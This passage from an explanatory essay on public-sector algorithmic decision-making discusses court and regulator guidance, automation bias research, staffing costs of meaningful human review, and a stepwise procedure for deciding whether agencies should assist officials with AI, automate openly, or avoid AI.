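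The Court applied a good test, since AI that a judge consults only after deciding can't have made the decision. Its evidence, the order of the paragraphs in the judgment, was weaker because a judge who had asked ChatGPT first could have arranged them the same way. A dated draft and a saved copy of the conversation would be better evidence, and even a very poor court could afford to keep them.

The Court set out 12 principles for the judiciary, including human control, verification and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. It also gave the judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, four months to issue guidance. The resulting *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024) reports that 91.68% of the people the council surveyed thought guidelines were necessary. The council had also partnered with UNESCO, which was drawing up its own guidelines for courts.

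A rule requiring judges to verify a chatbot's answers is easy to adopt but takes time to follow. A judge who turns to a chatbot because of a backlog has little time to check its answers, so the court also has to decide which other work can wait.

### The least that would work

A workable minimum requirement would reserve officials' time for cases where a machine's mistake would hurt someone. Requiring an official to review every file would not be enough, because staff at the Los Angeles court already review every request.

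Before a refusal based on a machine's finding took effect, the authority would tell the person which record counted against her. It would accept new evidence in person as well as online. An official with the power to set the finding aside would then consider her response. Bee, for example, needed to know the registration number of the car she supposedly owned, and to meet someone who could remove the car from her record.

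In South Africa, this would take far fewer people than checking every application. The agency turned down about 5.7 million of the 14 million applications in March 2023. If one in ten of the rejected applicants had answered, and each answer had taken ten minutes to handle, the work would have taken 95,000 hours, or about 60 officials for a year. An authority that can't find that many officials could still let software approve clear cases, but it should not let software refuse anyone. The Treasury would rightly object that some ineligible people would then receive money. The state can absorb a wrongly paid R370 more easily than a hungry applicant can go without it, though the cost would add up across millions of cases.

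This rule would do little for debtors in Los Angeles, because 94% of them never respond. The court there could instead send back to the debt buyer every request in which the assistant found a defect. The debt buyer would have a strong reason to reply, and a false alarm would require little more than a letter from it. Staff could then spend their time on the replies and on requests that the assistant had passed.

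Two further requirements would apply everywhere. The contract with the supplier should entitle officials to see the record and the rule behind each finding, in terms they can explain to the person concerned. This would have helped Bee more than the source code. The authority should also check a random sample of the machine's findings before acting on them, and the sample need not grow with the caseload. Telangana could have sent officials to visit 300 of the families it was about to remove, which would have taken 600 hours at two hours a visit. If 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, they would have found about 22 mistakes before the state cancelled any cards.

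## How can officials' judgement be kept in use?

Telangana could have sent officials to 300 homes before it cancelled any cards, but the visits would have achieved little if the officials still had to accept what the database showed. An official needs time to look at a case and the freedom to act on what she finds. An agency can provide both in how it designs the screen, divides the work and treats staff who disagree with the software's output. Most of these measures take staff time, and researchers have tested only a few of them on working officials.

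The Dutch data protection authority published a detailed guide on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A government notice, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), lists the guide's themes as people, technology, design, process and governance. In the March consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), "people" covers what officials know and may take into account, "technology and design" what they see on screen, "process" their time and authority, and "governance" their training and the agency's own tests. Much of the draft consists of questions for an agency to ask itself, such as whether its staff could make the decision without the algorithm.

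The EDPS discusses similar issues in its 2025 paper. It has since turned the paper into a self-assessment for EU institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

### What the official sees

Officials improve on good software mainly by using information it lacks, as the best bail judges did. The Dutch draft notes that a misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, and that an address field may be empty because the address is secret for the person's protection. An official can spot both quickly if the screen shows the original entry and she is allowed to correct it or call the applicant. But calling takes time, and the applicant may find it intrusive. The draft also warns that people bring their own prejudices to any extra facts they consider.

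An official who records her own view before seeing the AI's has something to compare it with. Green cites experiments in which this improved the way people worked with algorithms. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests how it might help. It examines 206 answers that 27 people, none of them officials, gave before seeing an AI prediction that differed from theirs. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for whether the person or the AI was right, so a confident person may also keep a wrong answer. Everyone in this analysis judged first, so it can't show whether that order works better than seeing the AI's prediction first.

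Making a judgement before seeing the AI's doesn't remove the AI's influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a medical study, measured how far pathology experts moved from their own assessment towards the AI's, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. The average was 0.51, so an expert whose own estimate was 40 would typically end up near 50 if the AI's was 60. Experts moved further under time pressure.

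Having staff decide before the algorithm does also takes longer. The Dutch draft suggests doing this occasionally, as a test covering several decisions. An office could also require it for every refusal and a random tenth of other decisions, but would still need to watch for placeholder entries.

Links to the file take less staff time. If a draft refusal says Dana never reported a hazard, a link to the relevant pages lets the official check in seconds. In the default judgment trial, students with such links caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

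Explanations of how a model reached its answer have a worse record. Green cites experiments in which such explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. The EDPS describes a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The same paper cites research suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly when the task is hard and the explanation simple. Both results make sense if an explanation helps only when checking it is easier than doing the task. A page reference usually meets that condition, but it can't reveal an omission, because nothing links to page 31 if the model missed it. The screen could therefore also list the pages the draft doesn't cite, and an official with a few spare minutes could start there.

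The interface can also prompt the official to think. The Dutch draft suggests control questions, and neutral colours in place of a red score that implies guilt. A question on Marsh's screen might be which fact in the file counts most against the recommendation. *First Impressions* (2026), which is about shopping, cites a study in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made predictions of diabetes more accurate. A 20-second question adds about 5% to a seven-minute review, but would take up a third of a one-minute review. People also learn to click through any question they see 50 times a day. The draft suggests varying how results appear, but warns that this can change decisions, so two similar applicants might get different answers.

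Finally, the agency can ask officials for reasons whether they agree or disagree with the tool. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) warns that if disagreement needs more justification than agreement, a support tool can end up making the decisions without anyone noticing. The argument is persuasive, but Green lists written justification for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. If Marsh's council handles 12,000 applications a year, spending one minute on a reason for each takes 200 hours. The council could halve this by asking for reasons in a random half of all cases. Somebody also has to read a sample of the reasons and question Marsh about them.

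### What the office allows

Other safeguards don't help an official who has only one minute per file. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight, and "cool-down" periods after demanding decisions. The Dutch draft sets no standard time because cases differ, and advises managers to go through the process several times with staff to see how long it takes.

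The evidence for caseload limits is indirect. It comes from the pathology study and from Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and often sent debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, many staff who were supposed to validate these notices processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

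Raising Marsh's reviews from one minute to seven would increase the work on 12,000 applications from 200 hours a year to 1,400. The extra 1,200 hours are three quarters of a full-time job. If the council caps Marsh's caseload without hiring anyone, the queue grows, and applicants can lose their homes while they wait for a careful decision. A cap therefore works only if the council also adds staff or sends officials fewer cases.

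It costs much less to protect officials who override the system. Poland's job centres instead discouraged staff from overriding it. According to the Dutch draft, a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change, and a trainer who had helped design the tool warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check. The draft recommends telling officials in training that they can reject a result without suffering for it.

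The EDPS checklist goes further by giving operators "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault. In Michigan, an official who noticed the same false fraud charge in ten files could have used this authority to stop the letters. Such examples show the harm done when officials lack protection, but not how much protecting them improves decisions. Protection would also cover Cole, whose every override was wrong. Managers should therefore tell staff about both wrong overrides and wrong agreements, and reserve discipline for carelessness. Even this carries a risk, because officials who feel watched may question the algorithm less, as the Dutch draft notes.

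The office can keep officials in practice by having them decide some cases without AI. If Marsh did this for a tenth of her applications and each took three minutes longer, it would add 60 hours of work a year. Nobody has established how many cases she needs to decide this way to keep her skill. Her unaided decisions may also be worse, so she should look at the score before the letter goes out. For tools that select files, the Dutch draft suggests adding randomly chosen people the algorithm did not select, so that officials can't assume every file deserves suspicion.

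Training can teach officials where the software fails. The homelessness software that was wrong in half of all cases involving mental illness would be much less dangerous if the staff using it knew this. The Dutch draft proposes testing whether officials know how often the algorithm is wrong and which groups it flags more often. It also cites an Austrian court ruling that staff need training so that they don't accept the software's results uncritically.

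The EDPS cites research on process control in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. Green cites reviews showing that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Training therefore probably reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. It also goes out of date, since officials may keep looking for old mistakes after an update has introduced new ones. In its checklist, the EDPS asks agencies to reassess human oversight whenever the system changes.

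Auditors use seeded errors to measure an office's performance, but the errors can also keep officials alert. The Dutch draft recommends recurring tests with misleading outputs, and the EDPS checklist limits such tests to situations where they can't affect individuals. Reviewing one invented applicant for every 50 real ones would take Marsh 28 hours a year. She should learn immediately whether she caught the error, as airport screeners do. If managers use the results to punish people, officials will start rejecting sound recommendations to be safe, so the council also needs to count how often that happens.

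The EDPS checklist includes independent checks by more than one person for the most serious decisions, which roughly doubles the cost of checking. The second official may simply follow the first one's decision if she sees it, so the EDPS paper describes parallel checks, where neither official knows the other's view. Both may still defer to the same AI score unless they decide before seeing it.

### Checking as a full-time job

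These measures can turn an official who used to decide cases into someone who checks a machine all day. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Each person had 82 answers to check in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or to make sure borderline answers got fair marks.

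The participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI worked, contribute meaningfully, and have contact with others doing the same job. Faas and colleagues link these wishes to research on job design, which associates good work with stimulation, mastery, agency, relationships and tolerable demands. The workshops were small, didn't involve public decisions, and explored how people experienced the work, so they don't show that happier reviewers catch more errors.

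Marsh can't check only the interesting files, because the legal test of human involvement applies to each decision. Her council could instead give her fewer files to check and fill the rest of her week with interviews and appeals. The EDPS checklist recommends rotating staff between tasks to stop them from getting used to the machine.

Managers' priorities matter as much as variety. In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bank staff, private-sector employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a council's managers mainly want to shorten the queue, officials will probably notice, regardless of any prompts for reflection in the interface.

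### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks policymakers who focus on the official often start too late. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. He found none that required agencies to test how officials worked with an algorithm before putting it into use. He concludes from research on automation bias and harmful overrides that people mostly can't do what these policies expect.

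Green also argues that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. He argues that if the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have barred judges from using the score until it improved.

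Human oversight also shifts blame from the people who choose a system to those who use it. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose such a system mainly responsible. He would improve or stop using a tool that officials often have to override, and the EDPS checklist likewise advises against putting such a system into use.

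Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would write a report justifying the tool and showing that the proposed human oversight works. The evidence would come from experiments, first with lay people because they are quick and cheap to recruit, then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018, with a public meeting before the city council votes.

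Defenders of case-by-case review can reply that advance approval relies on a tool's average performance. A tool may pass every test and still wrongly refuse a woman whose address is secret, and someone has to look at her case to find the mistake. Green partly agrees, citing the scholar Reuben Binns's view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context.

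Newer evidence also makes Green's conclusion about people look too general. The Colorado child protection teams made better decisions with a risk score, and the law students caught most of their assistant's errors. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. But these findings strengthen his case for testing. The judges who overrode their algorithm badly also had discretion and experience, so nobody could have known which arrangements worked without measuring them.

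The trials he proposes take hundreds of hours of officials' time, and approval of one model may mean little after the supplier replaces it. The reviewing body also needs power over how the model is used. In 2020 the UK exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

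Green would normally leave decisions to people until an agency can show that a tool helps. This is hard on claimants if the existing office is as congested as Missouri's call centre, though he notes that an agency can reject an algorithm and still change other things. His burden of proof still seems right for tools that can lead to a refusal. An agency that accepts it can still have officials look at individual cases, provided the agency shows what those officials contribute.

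### Automating openly

Green would also let software make some decisions with little or no human involvement. When a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, he thinks too much human involvement could make the results worse. The agency would then say openly that software decides, stop having officials sign the letters, and have them work on appeals and hard cases instead.

This suits decisions with exact rules, reliable records and mistakes that are easy to reverse. An exact rule isn't enough by itself. South Africa's income limit was exact, but a bank deposit was poor evidence of income.

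| Decision | Discretion | Can records settle the facts? | Sensible course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Dana earned enough to qualify | None | Usually | Automate openly |
| Whether to renew a benefit when nothing has changed | Little | If the records agree | Automate renewals and send possible refusals to an official |
| Whether short staffing gave Dana good reason to quit | Some | No | Assist the official, if a trial shows a benefit |
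| Who gets priority for a council flat | Often considerable | Only partly | Assist the official, if a trial shows a benefit |
| Whether to believe an asylum claimant | Considerable | Rarely | Leave the judgement to the official and test even search tools first |

People affected by an automated decision have to know that software made it, and why. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* says the purpose of an explanation is to let people check the data and exercise their right to challenge the decision. The need to explain decisions favours simple rules. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*, the Dutch regulator thinks organisations can explain small rule-based systems but can't yet adequately explain opaque models such as large neural networks. A benefits agency that let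 such a model decide alone would probably breach its duty to explain.

Green gives the main objection to relying on appeals, which is that people have to ask for a human after the decision has hurt them, many don't know how, and the remedy may be slow. So open automation needs the same minimum as a poorly staffed office, which is that no refusal takes effect until the claimant has had a chance to respond to the record against her and an official has considered any response. If she already receives the benefit, payments should continue in the meantime. The agency should also check a random sample of unappealed refusals and name a director who is accountable for the system.

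Unusual cases need a route from the automated process to an official. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when, for example, a person's declared income conflicts with the records. But it warns that systems often fail to detect cases they can't handle, so claimants should be able to ask for an official from the start.

Suppose an agency renews 100,000 benefits a year, and 80,000 of the renewals are straightforward. If officials spend a minute signing each of these, automating them openly would free about 1,333 hours, enough for more than 2,600 half-hour interviews. Claimants won't get that extra time if the agency cuts staff instead. Trainees will also need some straightforward cases to learn from, and officials who handle only the hardest cases will need a lower caseload.

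### A procedure for choosing

An agency could choose between assisting its officials, automating openly and doing without AI in the following way.

1. Identify what is going wrong and at which stage of the decision. Some remedies, such as less frequent renewals, need no AI. Do not go ahead with any use that would be wrong even if the tool were perfect. Green thinks police face recognition falls into this group.

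2. Find out how much discretion each stage involves. Give 50 closed files to three experienced officials, who decide them separately and then compare their reasons. Some differences will be slips. If the officials still disagree after correcting these, and each outcome is lawful, the stage involves discretion.

3. Test the tool alone on a random set of closed files. Count wrong grants and wrong refusals separately, and break both down by group. If the supplier won't allow the test, or the tool fails a group that officials couldn't identify and protect, don't use it.

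4. If the stage involves no discretion, the records are reliable and the tool makes fewer mistakes than officials do, automate it openly with the safeguards above. Check first that the law permits this, then go to step 7.

5. For everything else, have officials decide closed cases with and without the tool at their normal pace. Use it only if they decide better with it, or equally well in less time. If the tool alone beats them, look at the cases where they rejected its advice. They may have been wrong, in which case links to the file and better training might help, or they may have used discretion that the answer key counted as error.

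6. Calculate the hours that proper review will take. For Marsh's 12,000 applications, seven-minute reviews, written reasons, unaided cases and seeded errors add up to about 1,700 hours a year. If the council will pay for only 200, she can properly review about 1,400 applications. It should then find more staff or limit the tool to the number she can handle.

7. Publish the test results and the staffing plan, and seek approval from a body that can refuse it. For Marsh's council, this could be the elected councillors at a public meeting.

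8. Before launch, decide which results would stop the tool, such as a low detection rate or a run of successful appeals from one group. Give the approval an expiry date and repeat the tests after every major update. If the agency does switch the tool off, its officials will have to decide every case themselves, so they should keep practising while it is on.
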